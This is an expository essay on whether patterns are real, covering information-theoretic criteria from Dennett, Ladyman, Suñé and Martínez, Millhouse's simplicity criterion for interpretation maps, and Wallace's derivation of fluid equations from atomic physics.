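Under this limit, a pattern is not real if only an impossible observer could use it, and such an observer cannot make other patterns redundant. A demon who knew the position and velocity of every molecule might not need the concept of pressure, but if physics rules out such a demon, that is no reason to deny that pressure is real. McAllister objects that this uses current physics to decide what is real, when the criterion was supposed to come first.

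### A pattern padded with noise

Suñé and Martínez argue that the definition does not enforce the principle behind it. To show this they use conditional Kolmogorov complexity, $K(D \mid P)$, which is the length of the shortest program that prints D when it can use P as an input. The information that P carries about D is the number of bits that having P saves:

$$I(D:P) = K(D) - K(D \mid P)$$

In their simplified version of the 2007 definition, P is real if there is some data set D for which

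$$I(D:P) > 0 \quad \text{and no } Q \text{ has both } K(D \mid Q) = 0 \text{ and } K(Q) < K(P)$$

So P must help describe D, and nothing simpler than P may describe D completely. Requiring P itself to describe D completely would be too strict, because most patterns that scientists study are partial. For example, geneticists study CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the base C is followed by G unusually often. Knowing where all the islands are is not enough to write out the genome.

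The counterexample starts with three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each. Joined together they make A, and two copies of A make the data set D, which is 1,200 megabytes long. The shortest program for D takes just over 600 megabytes, because it has to contain A. Someone who has A needs only a program of about 54 bytes that prints it twice. Someone who has only A1 needs a program that contains A2 and A3.

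Now let Q be A1 followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated random bits. Q is exactly as helpful as A1, because a program can throw away the random bits.

| Pattern | Its own complexity | Needed to complete D | Information about D | Real in 2007 version? | Real in Suñé and Martínez's version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MB | 54 bytes | 600 MB | Yes | Yes |
| A1 | 200 MB | 400 MB | 200 MB | Yes | Yes |
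| Q | 400 MB | 400 MB | 200 MB | Yes | No |

Q is obviously redundant, but the 2007 definition does not exclude it. The definition would exclude Q only if some complete description of D were simpler than Q, and every complete description takes at least 600 megabytes. It also admits any other string that carries some information about D and is simpler than D's shortest program. Anyone can therefore produce new "real" patterns by adding noise to old ones.

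Suñé and Martínez's version of the definition has no separate condition that P be projectable, but adding one would not exclude Q. Someone who has Q can predict the second appearance of A1 in D, just as someone who knows A1 can.

Nor can we simply prefer the shorter of two patterns. The first half of A2 is shorter than A1, but it is no substitute for A1 because it carries information about a different part of D. What matters is whether one pattern carries the same items of information as another. Information theorists have no agreed general way to measure this, but Suñé and Martínez found that they could do without one. They call Q dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

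$$K(D \mid P, Q) = K(D \mid P) \quad \text{and} \quad K(P) < K(Q)$$

A pattern Q is dispensable for a data set if someone who has a simpler pattern P gains nothing from also having Q. On their definition, a pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set for which it is not dispensable. Someone with A1 needs another 400 megabytes to complete D, with or without Q, and A1 is simpler than Q, so Q is dispensable. A1 is not dispensable, because nothing simpler could carry all 200 megabytes of its information.

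### What the new criterion lets in

The new criterion rules out padding and also handles tolerance of noise well. Suppose Jones's bar code and Brown's longer rule both save bits on the same frame. Neither makes the other dispensable, because Brown's rule is more complex and Jones's leaves out some of the order that Brown found. Both patterns are therefore real, however many mistakes either man is willing to accept.

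It does much less to reduce the number of real patterns. Only a simpler pattern can make another dispensable, and A is more complex than A1, so A does not rule out A1. Taken literally, though, the non-redundancy principle should make A1 redundant, since someone who has A does not need A1 to reconstruct D. Suñé and Martínez are happy to keep A1 because researchers who had discovered only that A1 occurs twice in D would have learned something valuable about D. But almost every other stretch of A qualifies for the same reason, and a 600-megabyte string has about $10^{19}$ stretches.

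The new criterion also counts useless coarse-grainings as real patterns. Suppose someone records, a million times, whether the number of gas molecules in the left half of a box is odd or even. The record would look like a million coin tosses, but it carries about a million bits of information about the molecules, because it rules out every history of the gas that would have given different readings. No simpler string carries the same information, so the record meets the criterion. It is useless for predicting the next reading, and Ladyman and Ross's requirement that a pattern be projectable would have excluded it.

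Suñé and Martínez acknowledge another limit. If someone writes any random string twice and calls the result a data set, the string becomes a real pattern. Two copies of Q would make Q one too. They therefore restrict the definition to genuine data from empirical research, but leave others to work out what makes data genuine.

### Ladyman's later statement

In his 2024 chapter, Ladyman makes prediction central and offers no formal measure of complexity. His slogan is "to be is to be a real pattern". He uses "real pattern" to mean something that figures indispensably in projectable generalisations that predict and explain how the world behaves.

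The slogan is an alternative to Quine's view that what exists is whatever our best overall theory has to refer to. Quine imagined that theory as about physical objects and sets of them. Ladyman objects that this would exclude nearly everything scientists study, including most of what physicists study. Even the best fundamental physics is incomplete, so we could not yet say what exists by Quine's standard. We also could not simply add the objects of the other sciences to those of physics, because different theories can describe the same thing in conflicting ways. Engineers may treat an iron bar as continuous matter, while another theory describes it as a lattice of separate atoms.

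Pressure is indispensable in the sense that we cannot state the gas laws without it. "Indispensable" had a different meaning in the non-redundancy principle. The gas laws describe a system of about $10^{23}$ molecules with three variables, and nobody can recover the states of the individual molecules from those. Ladyman accepts that the patterns scientists find allow only an approximate or probabilistic recovery of the underlying system. The odd-or-even record is not indispensable in the new sense, since no generalisation needs it.

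A pattern can be indispensable even if it is reducible. Some metaphysicians accept higher-level things as real only if no lower-level theory can account for them. Franklin and Robertson (2021), in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, reply that this requirement would exclude viruses. Biologists can plausibly explain viruses in more basic terms, yet viruses are too important in scientific explanations to leave out.

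### More than one kind of measurement

Ladyman also wants real objects to be detectable by several independent kinds of measurement, which he calls triangulation. His main example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in about two grams of hydrogen, now put at $6.02 \times 10^{23}$. In the early twentieth century, some scientists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. Jean Perrin showed that very different methods gave roughly the same number. One relied on how tiny grains suspended in water thin out with height, and another on the grains' random motion. This agreement persuaded the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had been one of the doubters. If atoms had been an artefact of one method, there would have been no reason to expect the same figure from the others.

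Geologists first proposed moving plates to explain rocks and fossils on different continents, but the idea won general acceptance only after measurements of magnetism on the ocean floor supported it. Bogen and Woodward's example of weak neutral currents meets the same requirement for independent evidence, since physicists found them with two different kinds of detector.

This kind of agreement can also be understood as compression, because a physicist can state one number of molecules with some small corrections instead of a separate number for each experiment. This shortens the description by only a few bits. The agreement is good evidence because the methods have different likely sources of error. A count of bits does not take that into account, since ten readings from one faulty instrument would compress just as well.

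Ladyman claims that scientists should have several lines of evidence before they accept that something exists, and that a real object can be detected in more than one way. The history of atoms and plates supports the first claim well. The second is harder to establish, because something real could affect only one kind of instrument. We would then have poor grounds for believing in it, but it would still be real.

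### Why the Game of Life misleads

Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is a good analogy in some respects. Gliders persist although their cells keep changing, and they are visible only across more than a few cells and more than a few ticks. Gases are similar in the second respect, since a handful of molecules in a vast space has no useful pressure. But he thinks philosophers who take Life as their model of science will make mistakes.

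One reason is that Life contains only one kind of data, so the cells are the only evidence for a glider. Temperature, by contrast, affects the length of a metal rod, the colour of a flame and the speed of a chemical reaction, so scientists can check one kind of evidence against another. Life also has a lowest level that we know completely, whereas physicists have two fundamental theories, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, and no agreed way to combine them. A philosopher who starts from Life may assume that every science has an underlying bit map.

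Ladyman perhaps gives the most weight to his claim that the mechanism that makes Life work is hidden in the computer that runs it. He holds that the cells do not really interact and that gliders do not really cause anything. This argument is less convincing. Deleting a glider from the grid changes what happens to the eater in its path, and we could test the "Free Lunch" sign in the same way. Someone could also build the grid out of lamps and switches, each wired to its neighbours. His contrast with living things still holds, since an organism has to use physical and chemical processes to stay alive and a glider does not.

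### Indispensable to whom?

Someone who knew the state of every cell on a Life grid and had unlimited time could predict everything without mentioning gliders. So gliders seem indispensable only to predictors with limited time. Requiring that the predictor be physically possible removes some of this dependence on the predictor, because every physically possible predictor has limits. The requirement helps less with beliefs, because physics does not obviously forbid a machine that scans Ella's brain and predicts each of her movements. It would be strange if the reality of her beliefs depended on whether anyone could build such a machine.

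Ladyman has a better answer if he appeals to generalisations rather than single predictions. A machine that tracked molecules could predict what a sample of helium or nitrogen will do, but it would need a separate calculation for each. However fast it was, it would need the concept of pressure, or something equivalent, to state what the two gases have in common, which is that halving the volume doubles the pressure. The same might be true of beliefs, if people with very different brains behave alike because they believe the same thing.

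Our purposes still matter. Ladyman quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a particle if the distances between its parts do not matter for the investigation, so a planet can be a particle for some purposes. But the world determines whether treating it as one will work, and classical mechanics is useless for describing electrons whatever anyone's purposes are. Similarly, whether a channel is deep enough depends partly on the ship, but the captain cannot make it deep enough by deciding that it is. We choose which questions to ask about a gas, but not whether the average force on the walls follows a law or the odd-or-even count follows none.

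Cases are harder when two different sets of concepts support equally good generalisations about the same thing, as Jones's and Brown's interpretations of Ella might. We can then dispense with either set, but we need at least one of them. Suñé and Martínez anticipated this difficulty for strings, so their criterion discards the more complex pattern. But when the two patterns differ in complexity by only a few bits, which one is discarded can depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, so whether a pattern is indispensable would not depend only on how the world is.

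## Why does Millhouse judge patterns by the interpretation they need?

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross judge a pattern by how much it helps someone describe or predict data. Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, asks instead how much interpretation it takes to find the pattern in the system. We could find the text of a novel in the grains of sand on a beach if we were free to decide what each grain stands for, but the text would then come from our interpretation.

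### What a short description leaves out

Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, accepts the mathematics Dennett relied on, by which data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern, but objects to how Dennett applied it. High-level models are much simpler than low-level models of the same system, and Dennett took them to be compressed versions of the fine-grained data. If so, they must depend on patterns in those data, as every compressed file does. Millhouse argues that this account does not fit the way data scientists work.

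A description can be short simply because it leaves things out. The total number of heads in a million coin tosses fits into 20 bits, although the tosses have no pattern. Face recognition, the subject of several works that Millhouse cites, provides a less artificial example. In 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland described photographs of faces as mixtures of a few standard images, which they called eigenfaces. They chose the images that account for most of the variation between photographs, which are also the ones that allow the most accurate reconstruction. But much of that variation comes from the lighting. In 1997 Peter Belhumeur, João Hespanha and David Kriegman instead chose images that best separate one person from another, and their method made fewer mistakes when the light changed.

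Suppose two independent numbers fully describe each photograph: its brightness, with a variance of 100, and the distance between the eyes, with a variance of 4. If we can keep only one, keeping the brightness leaves an average squared error of 4, while keeping the distance leaves an error of 100. Brightness is therefore the better choice for rebuilding the photographs, but the distance is more useful for identifying the people in them, because it stays the same when the light changes.

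A label such as "smiling" has even less to do with compression. If a receiver already knows whether the person in a photograph is smiling, the best possible description of the photograph can be shortened by at most one bit on average, and sending the label uses up that saving. The photograph may still be highly compressible, because neighbouring dots tend to have similar colours, but that has no bearing on whether smiles are real.

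Dennett could reply that one high-level fact often bears on many records. A sender who codes each frame of a 1,000-frame film separately in effect repeats who is in it a thousand times, and naming the actor once avoids the repetition. This saving is real, but someone has to demonstrate it in each case, because a simple high-level model does not guarantee it. Millhouse concluded that his argument undermines the traditional justification for real patterns, and that anyone who wants to defend them needs a revised research programme.

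### Two calculators

Even a model that predicts well and saves bits may be wrong about what is inside the system. Millhouse (2022) argues in *Really Real Patterns* that predictive economy cannot separate two algorithms with the same inputs and outputs. Two calculators, for example, could work out 900 times 7 in different ways. One adds 7 nine hundred times. The other doubles 7 nine times, giving 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 sevens, then adds the results for 4, 128, 256 and 512, which takes twelve steps in all. Both print 6,300, and they agree on every other multiplication too. Their tables of inputs and outputs are therefore identical, and we cannot tell from the shortest description of such a table which calculator produced it.

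Millhouse grants that richer data, including processing times, might distinguish the two algorithms. But Dennett never said how rich the data must be before we can draw conclusions about the things a model posits, and Millhouse finds no answer in information theory. We could also record the calculators' internal states and apply Dennett's criterion to those. Millhouse replies that the states would then no longer be something the model posits to explain the data, because we would have had to identify them before we could record them.

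In a 1981 paper that Millhouse cites, Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that converses like an intelligent person for an hour just by looking up each reply in an enormous stored collection of sensible conversations. If having beliefs is only a matter of behaving in ways that the intentional stance predicts, the machine has beliefs. Block thought that intelligence also depends on how the machine arrives at its replies, and what happens inside a system also matters under Millhouse's criterion.

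### A rock that runs any program

Once we look inside, we have to decide which physical states count as which states of the model. Hilary Putnam, in *Representation and Reality* (1988), and John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), argued that this decision can make the idea of running a program meaningless.

Under a suitable interpretation map, a rock goes through the same states as a machine that goes through A, B, A, B, A. Over five minutes, the rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so no physical state recurs. The map can therefore label the rock's states in the first, third and fifth minutes A, and those in the second and fourth B. A map like this can be made for a program of any length. Searle said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

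If every rock runs every program, we say nothing about a brain or a laptop when we say that it runs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that people pay more for more powerful computers, so they evidently think there is a difference. Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, distinguishes most philosophers' complaint that too many systems compute from Millhouse's complaint that we cannot choose between the many computations a single system performs.

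In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, the physicists David Wolpert and Jan Korbel (2025) give a mathematical argument for the second complaint. They start with a system that can run any program it receives as part of its input. Suppose we consider only the inputs that contain one particular program, and label each by the rest of its contents. Under these labels, the system is a machine for running that one program. Since there are infinitely many programs, the system performs infinitely many computations. This is no stranger than a laptop being able to run either a game or a spreadsheet, and the proof does not cover rocks. But a laptop's designers chose in advance how to read its states, and nobody did so for a brain or an ant colony. Wolpert and Korbel call the question of which computation to privilege ill-posed, but they also consider answering it a necessary first step.

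An obvious reply to Putnam is that his map covers only what the rock happened to do. A calculator would have given a different answer if someone had pressed different keys, and a proper map should get such cases right too. The philosopher David Chalmers found in 1996 that this requirement rules out less than one would hope. A device that only records keystrokes, for example, always contains the full list of inputs, so someone can build a map that runs any program on that list and treats the result as the device's computational state. This map is right whichever keys people press, although the map does all the calculating. Researchers who fit very flexible maps to neural networks likewise risk crediting the network with calculation that the map does.

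### Counting the bits in the map

Millhouse's answer is to charge for the map. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, defines an interpretation of a physical system $P$ as an abstract machine $M$ as a pair of functions:

$$I = (S, C)$$

The function $S$ maps each state of $P$ to a state of $M$, and $C$ maps each input of $M$ to something a person can do to $P$. For a calculator, $S$ maps electrical charges to numbers, and $C$ maps the input 7 to pressing a particular key. The interpretation must also be correct in counterfactual cases. Its complexity $K(I)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes both functions, and a shorter program means a better interpretation. As Williams states the rule, $P$ implements $M_1$ more genuinely than $M_2$ if the best interpretation of $P$ as $M_1$ is better than the best interpretation of $P$ as $M_2$.

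On its own, this rule would favour machines that do nothing. The map "call every state 0" is very short, and it turns any object into a machine that stays in state 0. Millhouse therefore judges the length of the map relative to $K(M)$, the complexity of the machine. He admits in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (Millhouse 2018) that he had been vague about exactly what $K(M)$ is.

The comparison with $K(M)$ is necessary for the rock too, because a map for a rock need not be an astronomically long table. A rock that warms steadily in the sun can serve as a clock, so a map can compute the time from its temperature and run the program for that many steps. Such a map needs little more than the program itself. The same is true for the keystroke recorder, so in both cases $K(I)$ is about as large as $K(M)$. If a laptop is running a program of ten million bits, by contrast, the map only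 has to specify where the program keeps its variables and how it encodes them, which should take far fewer than ten million bits.

*Really Real Patterns* extends the idea from computers to patterns in general. A pattern is well instantiated when a short program computes a faithful interpretation of the system as having that pattern. For a system that changes in steps, we can write the requirement of faithfulness as

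$$f(T(p)) = t(f(p))$$

where $f$ is the interpretation map, $T$ takes a physical state $p$ to the next one, and $t$ does the same for the states of the model. We should get the same result whether we let the system take a step and then interpret it, or interpret it first and let the model take the step.

### A box with ten switches

Suppose a box has ten switches, each up (1) or down (0), so it has 1,024 possible states. At each tick, the first two switches advance one step through the cycle 00, 01, 10, 11, and the other eight stay where they are. The model is a four-state clock that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3.

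The rule "read the two leading bits" is a faithful map and takes a few dozen bits to write in a reasonable programming language. An arbitrary map needs a table that lists one of four model states for each of the 1,024 physical states, which takes 2,048 bits at two bits per entry. There are $2^{2048}$ such maps, so nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the table.

Requiring faithfulness rules out most of these maps, but it leaves many besides the sensible one. For each of the 256 settings of the other eight switches, we can choose freely which position of the leading switches to call 0, and the box will still keep in step with the clock. This gives $4^{256}$, or $2^{512}$, faithful maps. They all correctly predict what the box would do from any starting state, but fewer than one in 4,000 of them has a program shorter than 500 bits.

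| Interpretation map | Faithful? | Length of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Read the two leading bits | Yes | A few dozen bits |
| Choose a zero for each setting of the other eight switches | Yes | Usually about 512 bits, plus the rule |
| Give each state a random place on the clock | Almost certainly not | About 2,048 bits |
| Call every state 0 | No | Very short |

In a passage reproduced in Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*, Millhouse says that a map will be simpler if the physical states it takes to the same model state resemble each other and differ from the rest. All 256 states that count as 0 under the sensible map begin with 00, while those that count as 0 under a typical alternative faithful map share only the fact that a table lists them together.

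Mathematicians measure similarity in several ways. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single symbols that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The algorithmic information distance, which Charles Bennett and colleagues defined in 1998, is roughly

$$E(x,y) = \max\{K(x \mid y),\, K(y \mid x)\}$$

or the longer of the two shortest programs that turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. If we flip every bit in a million coin tosses, the edit distance between the old string and the new one is very large. Their information distance is tiny, because "flip every bit" is a short program in both directions. Millhouse describes his criterion as closely related to information distance. One difference is that the map $S$ has to work in only one direction. We need to get from the switches to the clock, but nobody could work out the other eight switches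 from the clock.

### Why the length of the map should matter

It is not obvious why a pattern should be less real because it takes a long program to find it. One justification is that the length of the map limits how much an interpreter can have added. Let $h$ be the full history of a system's physical states and $m$ the matching history of the model. Anyone who has $h$ and the map can calculate $m$, so

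$$K(m \mid h) \le K(f) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the map takes 40 bits, then at most about 40 bits of the model's history came from anywhere other than the system. If it takes a million, the system may have contributed nothing.

In cryptography, for example, a one-time pad scrambles a message with a random key as long as the message. One key turns the scrambled text into a love letter, and another turns it into a recipe of the same length. So if someone produces a love letter from the text, we learn nothing about the text until we know where he found the key. But we do learn something about a scrambled text if a 256-bit key turns it into an entire readable book, because there are only $2^{256}$ such keys, far too few for one of them to produce a book by chance.

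The inequality sets only an upper limit, however. A long map shows only that the interpreter could have supplied the structure. The love letter may be exactly what the sender wrote, but we would have to find that out from the sender, because we cannot determine it from the scrambled text alone.

### The dead salmon

Millhouse argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real the pattern is likely to be. In a Santa Fe Institute article about *Really Real Patterns*, he says that people look for patterns "on a hair-trigger" and gives a dead salmon as an obvious case of a pattern that is not there. Researchers scanned the salmon's brain in an MRI machine and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. They intended the experiment to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data, since turning scanner measurements into a map of brain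 activity takes interpretation. The article contrasts the salmon with other scans that give compelling evidence of brain activity that corresponds to navigating a landscape.

A simplified, imaginary scan illustrates how such a signal might arise. Suppose a scanner divides the brain into 8,000 small blocks, or voxels, and researchers show the salmon a picture in some of the experiment's ten periods. If each voxel's reading goes up or down at random in each period, the chance that a given voxel matches the schedule of pictures all ten times is one in 1,024, so about eight voxels will match. The researchers could then report that one of these voxels responds to pictures. But picking out one voxel from 8,000 takes 13 bits, so the interpretation uses more information than the match contains, since the whole schedule has only ten bits.

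Thirteen bits would be very short for a map of the box with ten switches, but it is too long here because there is so little for the map to account for. If the same voxel kept matching the schedule for another hundred periods, 13 bits would be short for what the map got right. We therefore have to judge a map's length against how much it gets right, including on data that nobody used to choose it.

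### Virtual memory

Ordinary computers might seem to be counterexamples to the simplicity criterion. The computer scientist David Joslin pointed out in 2006 that real machines manage memory in complicated ways. Under virtual memory, for instance, the operating system moves blocks of data around and sometimes puts them on a disk, so a program's variable may be somewhere else a second later. A map listing all these places would be very long, although the computer is certainly running the program.

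Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity, and that such cases may even favour a simplicity criterion. One reason to agree is that the operating system keeps a table of where it has put everything. Because this table is part of the computer's physical state, the map does not have to contain it. The map needs only a short instruction to look things up in the table, as the computer itself does.

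Joslin also imagined a harmless virus that calculates digits of pi. It carries out a few steps on one computer, then moves to the next with the digits it has found so far. Millhouse sees nothing unusual in what happens on each computer, but he is interested in what makes all the steps parts of one computation. He believed nobody writing about implementation had yet explored that question.

Millhouse also denies that simulating a machine is enough to implement it. So people who hope to survive as simulations of their own brains would have to make sure the simulations also meet the further conditions.

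### Which computer, and which switches?

A critic could invent a programming language in which one of the contrived maps for the box is a one-letter command. Millhouse answers that different reference computers agree closely enough for practical purposes, which again relies on the invariance theorem. A translator from the invented language into an ordinary one would have to contain the contrived map's 512-bit table, so the critic has moved the table from the map into the language. Choosing the language before looking at the box prevents this. The choice of language would then affect only the ranking of maps that are nearly tied.

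A more serious difficulty is that every map starts from some description of the physical states. We can take one of the contrived but faithful maps for the box and describe each state by ten new digits. The first two give the state of the clock under the contrived map, in binary, and the last eight give the other eight switches as before. This description loses no information, but the contrived map now consists of reading the first two digits, and the sensible map needs the 512-bit table.

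The laws of the box look exactly the same in the new notation as in the old. The first two digits advance by one at every tick, and the other eight stay as they are. So the reason to prefer the old description comes from how the box interacts with other things, not from how it changes by itself. A person can wire a lamp to a single switch, but she would have to inspect all ten switches and consult a table to find the new leading digits.

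Millhouse says that the accuracy of fundamental physical models needs a separate discussion, and that deep questions about higher-level models remain even if we assume that the low-level model is accurate. That is a fair way to divide the work, since a neuroscientist does not have to defend the concept of voltage before she asks what a neuron does. But it makes his conclusions about which higher-level patterns are real conditional on the low-level variables being the right ones. *Computation in Context* (2024) takes another approach. It defends the view that a system computes only relative to a way of labelling its states, but that there can be non-arbitrary grounds for choosing the labels. The lamp suggests what such grounds might be. Since they depend on physics, McAllister would object to them as he did to Ladyman and Ross's physically possible observers.

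### More or less real

On Millhouse's criterion, implementation is a matter of degree. He recognised that some readers would dislike this and considered versions with a threshold, but he did not endorse them. A threshold would be hard to justify, since if it were set at, say, 500 bits, a pattern would stop being real when its map grew to 501.

Judging patterns by degree suits the idealised models that scientists use. No real buyer is perfectly rational, but some markets behave much more like a collection of perfectly rational buyers than others do. In his interview with the University of Arizona, Millhouse rejects the conclusion that all scientific models are to some extent useful fictions, and says that information theory can help explain how imperfect models tell us about reality. He also allows a map to cover only some of a model's variables, so an economist can check whether market prices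 follow the model without looking for perfect calculations in the buyers' heads.

It is less clear what degrees mean for existence. One box can be a better clock than another, but it would be odd to say that Ella's belief exists more than her neighbour's. It seems better to say that the criterion grades how closely a system matches a model, and to use "exists" only when the match is good enough for the purpose. Our interests would then matter again, but they would affect only where we draw the line, not how good the match is.

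A graded criterion also has to weigh simplicity against faithfulness, because a longer map can often remove some errors. We could add the length of the corrections a map needs to the length of the map itself, as the minimum description length principle does, but then a short map with many errors could tie with a long map with few, as Jones's and Brown's rules could tie.

Two interpretations can be exactly tied. Suppose an electronic gate gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high means 1 and low means 0, and "or" if those meanings are swapped. Both maps are equally simple and equally faithful, so the simplicity criterion gives no reason to prefer either. This fits Williams's main argument that we need one theory of when a system implements a computational structure and another of which computation it performs. Although Millhouse talks about interpretations,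 Williams classifies his theory as one of implementation. The gate has a definite structure, but whether it is an "and" gate or an "or" gate may depend on what the rest of the circuit does with its output.

### Is the stronger realism justified?

Millhouse claims that his criterion keeps the flexibility of Dennett's while committing us to a substantially stronger realism. This seems right for the two calculators. An engineer who examined the slow one's circuits could find a simple map from its states to the steps of repeated addition. To interpret it as doubling and adding, she would need a map that did most of the doubling itself. So there is a fact about which algorithm each calculator uses, even if nobody ever opens them. A criterion based only on inputs and outputs cannot establish which algorithm that is.

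The criterion could also give an answer about Ella where Dennett thought there was none, and that answer would depend on her brain. If Brown's account of her beliefs needed a much simpler map from her brain than Jones's did, Brown's would be the better account even if the two men won equally many bets. If both maps were about equally simple, neither man would be right, as Dennett held.

We do not have even a long map from brain states to beliefs, so nobody yet knows whether there is a short and faithful one. Finding one would be strong evidence that beliefs are well instantiated in the brain, but failing to find one would show very little, because a short description can exist without anyone having found it. The criterion is also risky for anyone who wants to defend the reality of beliefs. If beliefs turned out to need a very complicated map, we would have to call them less real, even though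 talking about them would predict what people do just as well as before.

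## How do the sciences connect structures at different scales?

Millhouse assumes an accurate lower-level description and asks how simple the map from it to a higher-level model is. Physicists have descriptions at many levels, and most of these are lower-level for one purpose and higher-level for another. The descriptions also seem to conflict about what exists. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, David Wallace (2024) asks how they can all be right.

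His example is a sealed box a few centimetres across that contains chlorine, water or molten iron. In one description, the box holds about $10^{24}$ atoms, with empty space between them, that obey Newton's laws and exert forces on their neighbours. Describing them completely takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ numbers, three for each atom's position and three for its velocity. In the other description, the box holds a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly from place to place.

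### Is the fluid just the atoms?

Some philosophers of science, including Fodor and Nancy Cartwright, deny that lower-level theories have any special authority over higher-level ones. On that view, we could accept both the fluid theory and the atomic theory without explaining how they are related. Wallace thinks this can't be right in this case, because physicists have derived much of the fluid theory from the atomic one. For dilute gases, they have calculated viscosity and heat capacity from the way molecules interact, and the results match measurements. It would be strange if the two theories were so closely connected mathematically but the things they describe were unconnected.

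Wallace objects to the more obvious answer, that the fluid is all the atoms taken together, because physicists don't use this idea when they derive the fluid equations. We can write any distribution of atoms as a sum of long and short waves, and in the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to some of the longest waves. The idea works even less well at smaller scales. Physicists identify quarks with excitations of a field, roughly as a wave is a disturbance of water, so a proton is not made of three quarks in the way a wall is made of bricks.

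Atoms are higher-level objects, as fluids are, and so is everything else in well-tested physics. An instrumentalist who says that only the atoms exist and that "fluid" is a convenient fiction would therefore, to be consistent, have to treat all of these objects as fictions, including the laboratory and the people in it.

Wallace calls a fluid a pattern in the behaviour of its atoms, and counts it as real because theories that include it explain and predict so well. A pattern can be a different sort of thing from what it is a pattern in. For example, physicists treat the vibrations of a crystal as a gas of particles called phonons, so what counts as an object in one theory is a kind of motion in another. Wallace first used this criterion to argue that the branching worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics are real, which is far more controversial than the reality of fluids.

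Wallace does not think patterns are the whole answer. Suppose two physicists use the same equations to make the same predictions, but only one of them adds that the fluid is real. Nothing in their work would show what they disagree about. Wallace thinks we can avoid this problem by starting with the mathematical relation between the theories and leaving the question of objects until later.

### From molecules to the fluid equations

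Physicists understand the connection between scales best for a dilute gas. The textbook derivation starts by replacing the list of molecules with a function $f(x, v, t)$, which gives the density of molecules near position $x$ with velocities near $v$ at time $t$. This step already discards a great deal of information, such as which molecule is which.

The function changes because molecules move and collide. To calculate the effect of collisions, physicists assume that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated just before they meet, which leads to the Boltzmann equation. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, but this assumption does not, because molecules that have just collided do have related velocities. Wallace points out that fluids and similar systems generally behave irreversibly, so physicists have to put a direction of time into the derivation somewhere.

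Averaging over the velocities at each place gives the density $\rho$, the flow velocity $u$ and the temperature. Collisions do not create or destroy mass, so the density at a place can change only if gas flows in or out:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \nabla \cdot (\rho u) = 0$$

This equation is not enough by itself because it contains $u$. The equation for $u$ contains the rate at which molecules carry momentum from place to place, the equation for that rate contains another average, and so on without end.

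Collisions let physicists stop. A molecule of air at sea level travels only about 70 nanometres between collisions and has several billion of them a second. The velocities at each place therefore settle almost immediately into a bell-shaped distribution that depends only on the local density, flow velocity and temperature. Small departures from it depend on how those three quantities vary nearby, so no further averages are necessary. For flows much slower than sound, the equation for $u$ becomes

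$$\rho\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + u \cdot \nabla u\right) = -\nabla p + \mu \nabla^2 u$$

which is a form of the Navier–Stokes equation. The left side is the mass of a small piece of fluid times its acceleration, per unit of volume. The right side adds the push from differences in pressure $p$ to the drag from neighbouring fluid that moves at a different speed. The drag depends on the viscosity $\mu$, which physicists can calculate from the collisions.

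Wallace says that the atomic theory instantiates the fluid theory. He means that some suitably chosen variables of the atomic theory approximately follow a rule that involves only those variables. The fluid description needs far fewer numbers than the atomic one. In a box five centimetres across, recording the density, temperature and flow velocity at points a millimetre apart takes about 625,000 numbers.

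The derivation fails when the distance between collisions is no longer small compared with the distances over which the flow changes. About 100 kilometres above the ground, a molecule travels more than ten centimetres between collisions, so the fluid equations give poor results for the air around a small object, though the Boltzmann equation still works. Ladyman gives similar examples. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, holds only if the volume changes slowly. Treating light as rays works only if its wavelength is small compared with the objects it meets. In such cases, physicists can often use the lower-level theory to work out where the higher-level one will fail.

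### When a grouping has a rule of its own

We can state exactly what it takes for a coarse-graining to have a self-contained rule. Let $T$ move the lower-level description one step forward in time, let $G$ be the coarse-graining, and let $R$ be the proposed higher-level rule. Then for every lower-level description $p$,

$$G(T(p)) = R(G(p))$$

This is Millhouse's faithfulness requirement with the coarse-graining as the map, so the two operations must give the same result in either order. $p$ can be a single state or a set of probabilities.

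The table describes a system that moves at random among four states. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state, and the last two columns give the total probabilities for two possible groups of states.

| State now | Next 1 | Next 2 | Next 3 | Next 4 | Next 1 or 2 | Next 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
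| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose we put states 1 and 2 in group A, and states 3 and 4 in group B. From state 1 the chance of being in A at the next step is 0.9, and from state 2 it is also 0.9. From either state in B it is 0.2. We can therefore forget the four states and use a rule with only two:

| Group now | Next A | Next B |
|---|---|---|
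| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

To check the condition, suppose the system is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 3. One step later, the four states have probabilities 0.35, 0.2, 0.275 and 0.175, so group A has probability 0.55. If we coarse-grain first, A and B each start with probability 0.5, and the two-state rule gives A the same probability, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

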